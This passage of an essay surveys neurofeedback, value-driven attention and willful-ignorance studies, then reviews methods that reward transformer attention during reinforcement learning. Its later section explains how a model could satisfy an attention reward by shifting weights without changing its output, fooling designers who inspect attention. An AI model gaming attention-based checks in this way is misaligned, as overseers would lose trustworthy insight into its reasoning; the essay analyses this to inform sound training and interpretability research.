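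A monkey can make a motor neuron fire by moving, but it might also have other ways to do so. Schafer and Moore (2011), in *Selective Attention from Voluntary Control of Neurons in Prefrontal Cortex*, chose neurons in the frontal eye field, which helps to direct both eye movements and attention. *Prefrontal Contributions to Visual Selective Attention* (Squire, Noudoost and colleagues, 2013), a review that Schafer and Moore co-wrote, describes the experiment. The monkey kept its eyes on a spot in the middle of an otherwise blank screen and heard sounds that tracked the neuron's firing over the last half second. Its reward depended only on the firing rate, which had to rise above a threshold in some blocks of trials and fall below one in others.

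The monkeys gained control of the neurons at most of the recording sites. To find out how, the researchers sometimes cut the sound partway through a trial and showed a set of shapes, with a reward for looking at a tilted bar. Each of these neurons responds to one part of the visual field. When the bar appeared in that part, the monkeys missed it more often if they had been lowering the neuron's activity than if they had been raising it. There was no such difference when the bar appeared elsewhere, so the monkeys hadn't just become more or less alert. They didn't make more or different eye movements either. They had apparently learned to control the neurons by moving their attention, although nobody had trained them to do so.

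The blocks that rewarded low firing resemble a penalty on an internal state. The monkey could conceivably have silenced the neuron and kept attending to the same place using neighboring neurons, but the missed targets suggest that its attention did leave. This is encouraging, although the monkey had nothing to gain by attending there while the sound was on. The more worrying cases are those where the penalized thought is useful to the agent.

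Training also changed what the neuron's activity indicated. A higher firing rate just before the shapes appeared was correlated with a stronger response to the target in the blocks that rewarded high firing, but with a weaker response in the blocks that rewarded low firing. A readout of attention fitted in one condition would therefore have been wrong in the other.

Human participants can know what the experimenter wants. *Selective visual attention to drive cognitive brain–machine interfaces* describes a study of twelve patients who had electrodes in the temporal lobe for medical reasons. They looked at two overlaid, half-transparent pictures and tried to make one of them clearer. A computer adjusted the pictures according to the firing of four neurons, and the patients could bring out the target by concentrating on what it showed. Concentrating on the target was both what the experimenters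 wanted and the obvious way to change the pictures. But because the computer used only four neurons, more firing from the one that preferred the target, or less from the others, was enough to improve the score.

### Paying people for a brain pattern

In *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation* (2011), Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues did not tell their subjects the purpose of the experiment. Ten people first looked at striped patches tilted at 10, 70 or 130 degrees while a scanner recorded activity in V1 and V2, the earliest visual areas of the cortex. The researchers fitted a decoder to identify the angle from this activity, and randomly picked one angle as each person's target.

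The next five or ten sessions included no stripes. The researchers asked each person to "somehow regulate activity in the posterior part of the brain" to enlarge a green disc that appeared six seconds later. The disc's size reflected the decoder's estimate of how likely the activity was to belong to the target angle, and subjects earned a cash bonus based on the average size. They learned to enlarge the disc on the first day. None of them guessed what it meant, and even after the researchers explained that it stood for one of three angles, their guesses about which one were no better than chance.

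The participants had nevertheless become better at recognizing the target angle in noisy images, but not the other two angles. Those who had produced more of the pattern in total improved more (a correlation of 0.87). Six other people who took only the tests did not improve. The recognition test measures something the decoder didn't score, so it provides the kind of second observation that a test for concealment needs.

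The disc alone would prove little, because countless different patterns of activity can earn the same bonus. Suppose a decoder reads two spots in the cortex with weights of 1 and −1. Activity of (2, 1) gives a score of 1, and so does (5, 4). With hundreds of spots, far more patterns share a score. Raising activity equally everywhere doesn't raise the score, which fits the researchers' finding that their subjects had not just raised activity across the whole area. The subjects' better recognition suggests that they found a pattern close enough to the real one to have the same effect.

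*Hebbian Plasticity for Improving Perceptual Decisions* (Huang, 2016) shows that the results could arise without any change in the early visual areas, if people had merely become better at deciding what they had seen. Shibata and colleagues had tried to rule out a role for higher areas by checking whether activity there predicted the decoder's score, and it explained less than 5 percent of the variation. They defend the method in *Response to Comment on "Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback"*. An independent test can therefore confirm that people learned something without showing where in the brain the learning happened.

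Ten people is a small sample, and the improvement was statistically significant at only one of four noise levels, so the result needs larger replications. Researchers have since used decoded neurofeedback to change emotional states too. *Computational methods in social neuroscience* explains that a person could learn to produce the brain pattern that goes with seeing a spider without ever knowing that it had anything to do with spiders. Simulations in *Self-regulation strategy, feedback timing and hemodynamic properties modulate learning* suggest that whether the learning works depends on the person's strategy, the timing of the feedback and the slow blood response that scanners measure.

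The subjects liked the bonus, but they could hardly have valued the pattern of brain activity that earned it, because they had no idea they were producing it. Shibata and colleagues tested what the subjects could see, but did not test whether they kept producing the pattern once the money stopped.

### Attention that outlasts its reward

Rewards can also train attention without any readout of the brain. Brian Anderson, Patryk Laurent and Steven Yantis showed this in 2011, with a design that *Pavlovian reward learning underlies value driven attentional capture* describes in detail. People first searched for a red or green circle among circles of other colors and reported the angle of a line inside it. Correct answers usually earned more money for one of the two colors than for the other. Then the payments ended, and people searched for the one odd shape, whatever its color. They were slower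 to find it when one of the other shapes was red or green.

In a follow-up, *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture*, Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011) made the misleading shape stand out physically. The shape slowed people more if its color had previously earned them a large reward rather than a small one, and this difference faded over several hundred trials.

Practice could explain the effect. *Reward can modulate attentional capture, independent of top-down set* points out that people had spent the training looking for those colors and may have kept doing so out of habit. Mike Le Pelley and colleagues therefore changed the design. *Distractors associated with reward break through the focus of attention* explains that in their version the color signaled how much money was at stake but was never on the target, so looking at it didn't help. The color that signaled more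 money still drew attention, even though it had only preceded the reward and people had not been paid for looking at it. Massa, Crotty and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating the reliability of target-color information modulates value-driven attentional capture*, find that the capture also depends on how reliably the color indicated the target, so past usefulness seems to matter as well as money.

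In these experiments, the internal state persists after the reward stops and interferes with what the person is trying to do. The state is more durable than compliance with a payment scheme, but it is an odd kind of value, because people's attention goes to red before they decide anything, including whether red is good.

### Which feature gets the credit

Attention also affects what a reward teaches. Most experiences have many features, and a reward doesn't come with a label that says which one earned it. In the example of the friend who is suffering, the learning rule split a reward of −1 equally between "friend" and "suffering". We can give each concept a share of attention $\alpha_i$, with the shares adding up to one, and let the share scale the update:

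$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + a\,\alpha_i\,(r - V)\,b_i$$

With equal shares and $a = 1$, both concepts end up at −0.5, as before. If 90 percent of the attention is on the suffering, the values are −0.1 for "friend" and −0.9 for "suffering", so the thought of the friend being well is only slightly unpleasant. If 90 percent is on the friend, the person learns from the same event and reward to dislike thinking about the friend.

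Yuan Chang Leong, Yael Niv and colleagues found evidence for such a rule in people in 2017. Their subjects chose among three options, each combining a face, a landmark and a tool. Only one of these categories affected the reward at any time. The researchers used eye tracking and brain scans to estimate how much attention went to each category. Models in which attention influenced both choice and learning explained the choices best, and prediction errors in the striatum showed the same influence. Someone who was attending to faces when a landmark earned the reward gave some of the credit to the face.

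Learning in turn changed where people attended. This can speed up learning, because a person who has found the right category can ignore the other two. It can also preserve a mistake, because a face that gets undeserved credit attracts more attention and so gets more of the credit for the next reward. This continues until enough expected rewards fail to arrive.

Psychologists have long disagreed about how learning changes attention. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* contrasts two classic theories. In Mackintosh's, attention grows for features that reliably predict rewards, while in Pearce and Hall's, it grows for features whose consequences are still uncertain, because there is nothing more to learn about the rest. When a reliable old cue takes on a new meaning, Mackintosh's theory predicts that the animal will learn it quickly because it is already attending to the cue. Pearce and Hall's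 predicts that it will learn slowly because it has stopped attending to the cue. Some models combine the two theories.

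## How people avoid thoughts that their own rewards punish

People can learn to direct their attention away from thoughts that hurt. In Byrnes's account, the brain detects a belief such as "my friend is suffering" and penalizes it, while learning beliefs and desires separately. People notice the suffering of those they care about and try to relieve it only some of the time, whereas they would do so reliably if that separation fully protected the reward.

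### Sympathy reward and approval reward

In two essays from November 2025, *Social drives 1* and *Social drives 2*, Byrnes divides the rewards from his proposed compassion circuit into types. Sympathy reward is the pleasure of thinking that a friend is happy, or the displeasure of thinking that a friend is suffering. With approval reward, a person feels good when a friend or idol seems to admire them and bad when one seems to scorn them. Imagining either has a similar but weaker effect.

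Sympathy reward gives people a reason to help, but also a reason to keep the penalty from occurring. Byrnes lists five ways in which it can fail to occur:

1. The person doesn't think about the sufferer at all.
2. They think about the sufferer, but not as a person. For example, they focus on a deformity instead of the face.
3. They see the sufferer as an enemy, which turns the penalty into a reward.
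4. They see the sufferer as unimportant, which weakens the penalty.
5. They believe that the sufferer is doing fine.

All five can happen innocently, but Byrnes thinks people also bring them about because the alternative is unpleasant. The third may be less reliable than it seems. One reader of *Social drives 1* pointed out that people can feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier and still want his side to lose. Byrnes has suggested that people can switch rapidly between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy, which might explain this case. But he says nobody has yet found the neurons that would control this switching.

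People can avoid disapproval in similar ways. Someone whose friends dislike their interests may stop talking about those interests, or find new friends. Powerful people can surround themselves with flunkies. Approval reward also depends on what others seem to feel, whether or not the person has earned their approval. Byrnes calls the search for credit a desire to help when it goes well, but when it goes badly, people pretend not to know about problems, compete for credit and sugar-coat bad news.

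Approval reward may still have some effect in private. Byrnes thinks that someone who is certain nobody will find out still feels slightly bad about breaking a norm, because the situation resembles earlier ones in which they got caught. He compares this to feeling nervous while sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, despite knowing that it can't get out. He says the effect might be very small and claims it only for the short term.

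### How desires influence beliefs

People can't believe whatever they like, because the brain corrects its beliefs when its predictions fail. Someone who wants cash doesn't keep expecting to find it in an empty wallet. But in *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes describes how desires can influence beliefs indirectly. Desires control what people look at, what they read and whom they talk to, and so they affect the evidence from which beliefs form. Someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent can search for news stories about violent socialists, read the top fifty and avoid thinking about how they chose them. Ordinary learning from those stories then produces a sincere belief.

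In the earlier example, the thought of a suffering friend came to score −1. If the friend sends a message that probably contains bad news, opening it scores about −1 and ignoring it scores 0, so the person leaves it unread. The person never forms the belief that the friend is suffering, although the reward has not changed any belief directly. As more messages go unread, the person's beliefs about the friend become less accurate, even though their predictive learning works perfectly on the evidence it gets.

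Desires also influence which ideas people pursue. In Byrnes's linear model, a thought's value is the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose someone is trying to open a coconut, and the thought of success is worth 2. A clumsy idea worth −0.5 still gives a total of 1.5, so they keep going. An engineer looking for flaws in their own design has to keep in mind the thought "and then it fails", which might be worth −2. Even a clever idea worth 0.5 leaves the total at −1.5, and the engineer soon stops looking. Organizations therefore often give the job of finding flaws to a separate team that wants the design to fail.

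This kind of motivated reasoning is rarer when mistakes immediately harm the person who makes them. People seldom deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. Someone who wrongly believes that a stranger is doing fine is usually not harmed by the mistake, so sympathy reward depends on a kind of belief that everyday experience does little to correct.

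People can't always avoid unpleasant thoughts, because they don't fully control their attention. A parent whose child has missed curfew may imagine an injury, then an arrest, then a murder. Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention, which keeps the mind on the source of the anxiety however unpleasant the thoughts are.

Avoidance can also leave the belief intact and remove only the gut reaction to it. In a comment on *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Byrnes suggests that many autistic adults found innate social reactions, such as the arousal from eye contact, so overwhelming in early childhood that they learned to relate to people in ways that don't trigger them. This explanation is speculative, and he offers no experiment to support it.

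### Willful ignorance

Economists have measured how often people avoid finding out whether they are hurting someone. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviews research based on a game that Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang introduced in 2007. A player chooses between $6 and $5 for themselves. In the open version, the player knows that taking $6 gives a stranger $1, while taking $5 gives the stranger $5. In the hidden version, the stranger's two amounts might be swapped, and the player can click a button to find out for free.

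In the open version, 26 percent took the selfish option, according to *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game*. In the hidden version, 63 percent did, and 44 percent never clicked the button.

Not clicking is odd because it should leave the player worse off. Suppose that knowing the stranger will get only $1 feels as bad to a player as losing $3. In the open version, the $6 is worth only $3 to them, so they take the $5. In the hidden version, the two arrangements are equally likely. If the player clicks, they take $5 half the time and $6 with a clear conscience the other half, for an average of $5.50. If they take the $6 without clicking, the stranger has an even chance of getting only $1. A penalty in proportion to that chance would be $1.50, which leaves $4.50.

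So this player should click. Staying ignorant is better only if the possible harm feels like a loss of less than $0.50, which is a sixth of the full penalty, while the expected harm is half of it. People who give up money when they can see the harm, but don't click when they can't, therefore seem to react to less than the expected harm. We would expect this if the penalty depends on thinking about the stranger and the player avoids doing so. It would also fit a penalty for knowingly being selfish, which is closer to approval reward than to sympathy.

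Linh Vu and colleagues pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in *Ignorance by Choice* (2023). On average, 40 percent avoided the information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone had it. The rate of ignorance ranges from 16 to 73 percent in the 14 studies that Grossman and Hua compare. It rises under time pressure and drops sharply when players see the information by default. Cues meant to evoke empathy made no difference, which counts somewhat against an explanation based on sympathy, though such cues could lead some people to look and others to avoid looking, so that the effects cancel out.

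Vu and colleagues favor self-image as the explanation, because ignorance lets people be selfish without seeing themselves as selfish. Bénabou and Henkel (2025), in *Identity as Self-Image*, describe selective memory and avoiding decisions as other ways to protect self-image. But Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, ran versions of the game in which image could play no part, with 6,421 subjects in all. They found that image matters substantially less than one might have expected. In an earlier version of the paper, they put its effect at less than half of what the usual method suggests.

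In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) had 878 people make three kinds of decision, with and without hidden information. The first set the player's own money against a donation to charity. The second was a choice between a fair split for two charities and a larger total. In the third, one option was better for a charity and nobody lost anything.

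| Decision | Chose to stay ignorant | Effect of hiding information on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Own money or a charity's | 22.5% | 12.1 points |
| Fair split or larger total | 20.4% | 12.5 points |
| One option simply better | 13.5% | 5.7 points |

Selfishness can't explain the second and third rows. Pesch and colleagues compared each person's choices across the three decisions and found that only 21 percent of those who stayed ignorant in the first decision, or about 5 percent of all participants, fit the strategic pattern. These people gave to the charity when they could see the consequences, took the money when they could avoid seeing them, and looked in the other two decisions. A third of those who stayed ignorant did so in every decision, which suggests that they weren't paying attention. Inattention is the first item on Byrnes's list, but here it lacks the motive.

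Another group stayed ignorant only when the two charities competed, and its members scored high on measures of concern for others. Pesch and colleagues suggest that these people may have wanted to leave a hard choice to chance. Sympathy reward could also explain why they stayed ignorant, because any choice might disadvantage one of the charities, and people who care more would find that more unpleasant to know.

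### Avoiding empathy

In *Empathy Is Hard Work*, Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019) let people choose whether to feel empathy, which the dictator game doesn't measure. On each trial, participants chose between two decks of cards with photographs of child refugees. With one deck, they only had to describe the child's appearance. With the other, they had to feel what the child was feeling. In 11 studies with 1,204 people, participants chose the empathy deck about 35 percent of the time.

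A penalty on the thought of suffering would not explain all of these results. Therapy Toronto's *Study suggests people often avoid empathy because of the mental effort involved* reports that participants also avoided empathy in some of the experiments where the photographs showed smiling people, although sympathy reward should make sharing someone's happiness pleasant. Cameron and colleagues conclude that people avoid empathy because it takes mental effort. Participants who rated empathy as more demanding avoided it more, and telling people that they were good at it eliminated the avoidance. Bohn's *People Often Avoid Feeling Compassion for Others* reports a later study that found people also avoid compassion when it feels like a lot of work.

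Effort and distress could both influence people's responses to the refugee photographs. An experiment could separate the two by offering a choice between equally demanding tasks, such as imagining the feelings of a suffering person or of a happy one. If people chose the happy person, that would be better evidence for a penalty on the thought of suffering.

### Trying not to think of something

Trying to suppress a thought directly often fails. In 1987, Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked students to speak their thoughts aloud for five minutes without thinking of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. The bear kept coming to mind. When the researchers then told these students to think of the bear, they thought of it more often than students who had been told to do so from the start. A 2001 meta-analysis by Jonathan Abramowitz and colleagues found a small to moderate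 rebound of this kind across controlled studies.

Wegner's experiment suggests that avoiding a thought works better when people don't have to suppress it, as when they leave a message unread or become absorbed in something else. To check that they aren't thinking of the white bear, people have to keep it in mind to some extent. The rebound was smaller when the students had a red Volkswagen to think about instead. These results are consistent with the idea that people learn to avoid painful thoughts, because a white bear is not painful and the students were following an instruction.

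### When sympathy leads to help

Most people look even when they could stay ignorant, and many give up money for others. In the open version of the 2007 game, 74 percent gave up a dollar for a stranger. In the experiment by tho Pesch and colleagues, 61 percent chose the charity over their own money, whether or not they could have stayed ignorant.

Daniel Batson and colleagues tested in 1981 whether people help only because they can't get away. Forty-four students watched a woman named Elaine, who was an actress, apparently receive electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Some would have to keep watching if they refused, while others could leave after two of the ten rounds. The researchers also led some students to believe that Elaine was like them, to increase their sympathy. Among students who thought she was unlike them, 64 percent helped when they would have to keep watching,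 but only 18 percent when they could leave. Among those who thought she was like them, the figures were 82 and 91 percent.

For the more sympathetic students, an easy exit made no clear difference. The test resembles Byrnes's open prison door because it gives people a chance to escape the penalty and shows whether they take it. But students who left the room would still have known that Elaine was suffering, even though they could no longer see her, and they may have expected to feel guilty later. The percentages are also imprecise because each group had only 11 students.

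Byrnes is more puzzled that anyone pays attention to a suffering friend than that people look away. He gives several reasons why people do pay attention. They like to imagine themselves as compassionate, anxiety holds their attention, and love or a general interest in other people may keep the friend in mind. One reader of *Social drives 2* described being intensely emotional as a child, finding empathy exhausting, and feeling little of it as an adult. Byrnes thought the story made sense, but wondered why the same thing doesn't happen to more people.

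He offered that reader a comparison with a park. Someone bothered by one piece of litter may pick it up, but someone who finds a whole dumpster's worth of trash will go to another part of the park. We can turn this into a rough model. Suppose that watching someone suffer costs $d$. Helping costs $c$ and ends the suffering with probability $p$, and looking away costs $a$, which includes any effort, lingering anxiety and shame. Helping then costs $c + (1-p)d$ on average, and it is the cheapest option when

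$$\frac{c}{p} < d < \frac{a-c}{1-p}$$

With $c = 0.5$, $p = 0.5$ and $a = 2$, the person helps if the distress is between 1 and 3. Below 1 they are not bothered enough, and above 3 they look away. A stronger sympathy reward can therefore turn someone who ignores suffering into someone who helps, or someone who helps into someone who looks away. If help works 90 percent of the time, the upper limit rises from 3 to 15. If looking away costs 4 instead of 2, it rises to 7. (The model treats $a$ as fixed. If greater distress is also harder to put out of mind, people will help over a wider range.)

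In this model, whether sympathy leads to help or avoidance depends mostly on how well help works and how hard it is to look away. In the open version of the game, a dollar is certain to help and the player can't avoid knowing the consequences, so most people give. In the hidden version, avoiding that knowledge takes almost no effort. When the game reveals the consequences by default, staying ignorant takes some effort, and far fewer people choose it. Blaming people is a less reliable remedy, because it can add to the distress as well as to the shame of looking away. Vu thinks that moralizing threatens people's self-image and so encourages willful ignorance. She suggests making the ethical option the default instead, and says researchers still need to test more systematically whether less moralizing would help.

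## Rewarding attention in neural networks

Designers can read a transformer's attention weights directly and train them. The first training signals for attention came from people. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) mentions a 2018 project that trained a text classifier to match its attention to human eye movements. *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* (Liu, 2026) lists later projects that used people's own reports of what they had attended to, or maps of human attention to pictures. These methods improved accuracy, but someone had to collect the human data for each task.

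Three recent designs need no such data. They use the attention a model produced while answering questions and a check on whether the answers were right.

### Reinforced Attention Learning

Each layer of a transformer computes several sets of attention weights in parallel, and each set comes from a part called a head. Reinforced Attention Learning averages the weights over all heads in the last layer. For each token $t$ that the model generates, it drops the weight on $t$ itself and rescales the others so that they add up to one:

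$$p^t(i) = \frac{\alpha_{t,i}}{\sum_{j<t} \alpha_{t,j}}$$

In the earlier example "refund order please", the attention weights for "please" were 31 percent on "refund", 44 percent on "order" and 25 percent on "please" itself. Dropping the weight on "please" and rescaling the other two to sum to 100 percent gives about 41 percent on "refund" and 59 percent on "order". Li and colleagues treat this distribution as a policy, as if the model chose at each step which earlier token to attend to.

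The model answers every question eight times. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight are right and a right answer earns 1, the right ones have an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. This method, called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), normally applies the advantage only to the words. Reinforced Attention Learning keeps the loss on the words and adds another:

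$$L_{\text{attn}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[A_t \,\text{JSD}(p^t_\theta \,\|\, p^t_{\text{old}})\big]$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage, $p^t_{\text{old}}$ is the attention when the model wrote the answer, and $p^t_\theta$ is the updated model's attention on the same text. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69. Lowering this loss keeps attention close to the old pattern after a right answer and pushes it away from that pattern after a wrong one.

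The added loss can't start a change in attention by itself. The derivative of the divergence with respect to $p(i)$ is $\tfrac12 \ln\frac{2p}{p + p_{\text{old}}}$, which is zero when the old and new attention are the same, as they are on the first update after the model writes its answers. The added loss has an effect only after something else, mainly the loss on the words, has changed the attention. Suppose an update has moved the weights on two tokens from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5). The added loss then pushes them back toward (0.4, 0.6) if the answer was right, and further in the direction they moved if it was wrong, whether or not that improves the attention.

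Li and colleagues tested the method on Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images and videos. They first trained it on 165,000 examples with written reasoning, then by reinforcement learning on 51,200 questions. It beat GRPO on all eight image benchmarks and on six of the seven video benchmarks. Some of the scores were:

| Benchmark | Original model | GRPO | Reinforced Attention Learning |
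|---|---|---|---|
| V* (small details in large images) | 70.7 | 68.6 | 73.3 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 84.0 | 81.7 | 86.4 |
| VizWiz (questions from blind people) | 71.2 | 67.9 | 71.7 |
| LongVideoBench | 57.0 | 57.9 | 60.1 |
| NExTQA (events in videos) | 73.7 | 70.7 | 74.1 |
| Video-MMMU (expert knowledge) | 47.6 | 49.7 | 48.6 |

On V*, the lead over GRPO grew from 1.6 points at the lowest image resolution to 6.3 at the highest, which is consistent with the method improving where the model attends.

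But GRPO left the model worse than the original on six of the eight image benchmarks, so avoiding that damage accounts for much of the lead. On VizWiz and NExTQA, the gain over the original model is about half a point. Since the new term mostly resists or amplifies changes that other updates make, it may help partly by keeping training steadier. A useful comparison would have been a penalty on every change in attention, whether or not the answer was right, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

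They also trained a version that answers without written reasoning, and it did better than the full method on four of the seven video benchmarks. They take this as evidence that training attention is valuable by itself, but they had no GRPO version without reasoning to compare it with, and dropping the reasoning may have helped on its own.

In another variant, the model learns to copy the attention of a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, on text that the smaller model has written. The loss is the divergence between the two models' attention, with no advantage term, so training has a definite target. Adding this loss to ordinary imitation of the larger model's outputs raised the V* score from 68.1 to 72.3.

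### The Attention Process Reward Model

*From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network to score patterns of attention as good or bad in themselves, which Reinforced Attention Learning does not do. This network, the Attention Process Reward Model, has about 46 million parameters, far fewer than the language model it scores. It takes the last layer's activations $H$ and an average of the attention weights $A$ from the last few layers, groups the tokens into 64 learned clusters, and follows the connections between clusters to produce a single score $S(H, A)$.

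To train this readout, the researchers have the language model answer each question several times and check the final answers. A ranking loss then teaches the scorer to put right answers above wrong ones by a margin of 0.2:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(0,\ 0.2 - (s^+ - s^-)\big)$$

If a right answer scores 0.5 and a wrong one 0.4, the loss is 0.1, and it disappears once the gap reaches 0.2. This loss alone would let the scorer ignore attention and rely on the activations. A counterfactual loss therefore takes a right answer, damages its attention map by deleting entries, shuffling tokens or adding noise, and asks for a lower score:

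$$L_{\text{cf}} = \max\big(0,\ 0.2 - [S(H, A) - S(H, \tilde A)]\big)$$

where $\tilde A$ is the damaged map. The counterfactual loss has a weight of only 0.05 against 1 for the ranking loss.

During reinforcement learning, the score adds to the advantage of every token in answer $i$:

$$A_{i,t} = A^{\text{base}}_{i,t} + \beta\,\big(S_i - \bar S\big)$$

where $\bar S$ is the average score of the answers to that question and $\beta$ is 0.3 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.1 for one with 4 billion. The extra term applies only when the answers include both right and wrong ones, so a question that the model always gets wrong earns nothing for attractive attention. In the example with two right answers out of eight, a wrong answer starts at −0.58. With $\beta = 0.3$, its score would have to be about 1.9 above the average before training made that answer more likely.

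The language model's attention changes as it learns, so the researchers periodically collect fresh answers and retrain the scorer on them. The average score rises between these updates, and it jumps at each one because the retrained scorer uses a different scale.

To check that the scorer uses attention, Han and colleagues shuffled the attention summaries and left the activations alone. The share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher fell from 78.55 to 62.54 percent for the smaller model and from 85.33 to 75.72 percent for the larger one. Guessing would give 50 percent. But without the counterfactual loss, shuffling made almost no difference on the smaller model (76.43 percent before, 76.16 after). A scorer that learns only to separate right answers from wrong ones apparently makes little use of how attention is arranged. The counterfactual loss makes it sensitive to the arrangement,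 but that loss includes shuffled maps, so the test partly repeats the training.

A comparison on another model, Qwen3.5-2B, is better evidence. The full scorer ranked 91.93 percent of pairs of math answers correctly, compared with 84.39 percent for a network of about the same size whose only input was the activations. The scores also reflect more than correctness. Among correct answers, they correlated at 0.36 to 0.40 with another language model's rating of the reasoning, and hardly at all with length.

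Han and colleagues added the score to three reinforcement learning methods, in five combinations of method and model. On average, pass@8, the share of problems with at least one right answer in eight tries, rose by 2.88 percentage points. Average single-try accuracy rose by about 0.8 points. More than half of the pass@8 gain comes from one benchmark, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, which has 30 problems. Four of the five combinations solved two more of its problems and the fifth solved one more. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the average gain was about one point. In a later test on Qwen3.5-2B, the gains were larger, at 4.78 points in mathematics and 2.96 in programming, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

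### Attention as a guide to credit

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a filler word gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, use attention only to decide which tokens deserve more of the credit. (They are a different group from the one behind Reinforced Attention Learning.)

They sort a model's heads by how far back each one attends on average, and take the 30 percent with the shortest reach and the 30 percent with the longest. The short-range heads show where a new phrase begins. Inside a stock phrase such as "by the way", these heads attend to the last word or two, but at the start of the next phrase they reach further back. The measure for token $t$ is its average distance to the tokens it draws on, with distances over 10 counting as 10:

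$$\text{WAAD}_t = \sum_{s \le t} \bar A^{\text{loc}}_{t,s}\,\min(t-s,\ 10)$$

The researchers use the long-range heads to find which tokens the model keeps attending to. For each token, they average the attention it receives from tokens 10 to 100 places later. Tokens with high averages, which they call anchors, tend to be definitions, intermediate results or decisions. Anchors often come at or just after the start of a phrase.

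The researchers tested whether anchors matter by forcing the model to write a different token and then letting it continue. In 87 percent of trials on 70 math problems, changing an anchor altered the rest of the answer more than changing a token that later got little attention. The difference was moderate, with an average word overlap with the original continuation of 0.53 for anchors and 0.63 for the other tokens.

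In training, the 40 percent of tokens with the highest values get 1.5 times the usual advantage:

$$\tilde A_t = \gamma_t A_t, \qquad \gamma_t \in \{1,\ 1.5\}$$

An anchor in a right answer gets +2.60 instead of +1.73, and one in a wrong answer gets −0.87 instead of −0.58. The best version combines both measures. If an anchor is predictable from the words just before it, part of its bonus goes to the first token of the phrase.

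The controls are stronger than those for the other two designs. With an 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 39.4 percent on five math benchmarks, and the combined version averaged 43.2. Boosting random tokens gave 39.6 and boosting all tokens gave 39.8, so the gain doesn't come from larger updates alone. Boosting the bottom 40 percent of tokens lowered the average to 32.5. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to reach a target, the combined version raised accuracy from 52.6 to 63.1 percent, compared with 55.0 for boosting random tokens.

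This design does little to encourage any particular attention pattern. Attention changes the size of an update but never its sign, and a wrong answer has a negative advantage regardless of what the model attended to. Li, Dong and colleagues also say that they don't treat attention maps as unbiased explanations of the model's reasoning.

### Different attention, same output

Suppose a head attends to three tokens whose values are 1, 2 and 3. Attention weights of (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both give an output of 2. In general, we can add any multiple of (1, −2, 1) to the weights without changing the output, as long as the weights all stay positive, as softmax requires. The entries of this vector sum to zero, so the weights still sum to 1, and its dot product with the values is zero, so the output stays the same.

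Real value vectors have many dimensions, which makes such coincidences less likely, but a long text has more tokens than dimensions. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that with $n$ tokens and value vectors of $d$ dimensions, a head's attention can shift in at least $n - d - 1$ independent directions, like (1, −2, 1), without changing its output. In BERT, a widely used early transformer, each head's value vectors have 64 dimensions, so a text of 512 tokens leaves at least 447 such directions.

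Han and colleagues use the same fact to argue for rewarding attention. Two internal processes can produce the same text, and a reward based on the text scores them equally, so they conclude that designers should score the attention as well. Their proof is correct, but it supports less than they want, because if the head's output is identical, so is everything the network computes from it, including the answer. In that case, the difference that the text doesn't show had no effect on the answer.

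The difference could still matter for other inputs. If the values change from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 5 and 3 while the weights stay the same, attention of (0.5, 0, 0.5) still gives 2 but (0, 1, 0) gives 5. Attention on one question may therefore indicate how the model would answer a slightly different one, which seems to be the best reason to score attention.

The same freedom lets a learner earn an attention reward without changing the head's output. Suppose designers reward weight on the second token because an expert looked there. Moving the weights from (0.5, 0, 0.5) to (0, 1, 0) raises the rewarded weight from 0 to 1, so the designers see the model attending to the right place. But the head's output for that input is still 2, so the rest of the network receives the same value as before.

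However, a network can't produce every alternative attention pattern. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts alternative weights only if the head's queries and keys could produce them. For short texts, there may be no such alternatives.

Brunner and colleagues propose looking only at "effective attention", which removes the part of the weights that has no influence on the output. In BERT, this eliminates some prominent peaks of attention on punctuation. Effective attention can be negative, however, so its values are no longer shares of a whole. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a different correction that restores proper shares and makes them unique. Designers could apply either correction before scoring attention, which would prevent agents from earning the reward in this way but not in the ways described below.

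### The debate over attention as explanation

For years before anyone proposed rewarding attention in language models, researchers had been arguing about whether a word with a high attention weight is responsible for a model's output. *Attention is not Explanation* found that in recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, attention agreed only weakly with another measure of importance, how much a small change to each word would change the prediction. The average correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, compared with 0.48 to 0.84 in simpler networks that didn't mix information between words. The researchers also searched for other attention patterns that would leave a prediction unchanged. For one bad film review, the model attended mainly to "waste", but a pattern that favored "was" gave the same prediction.

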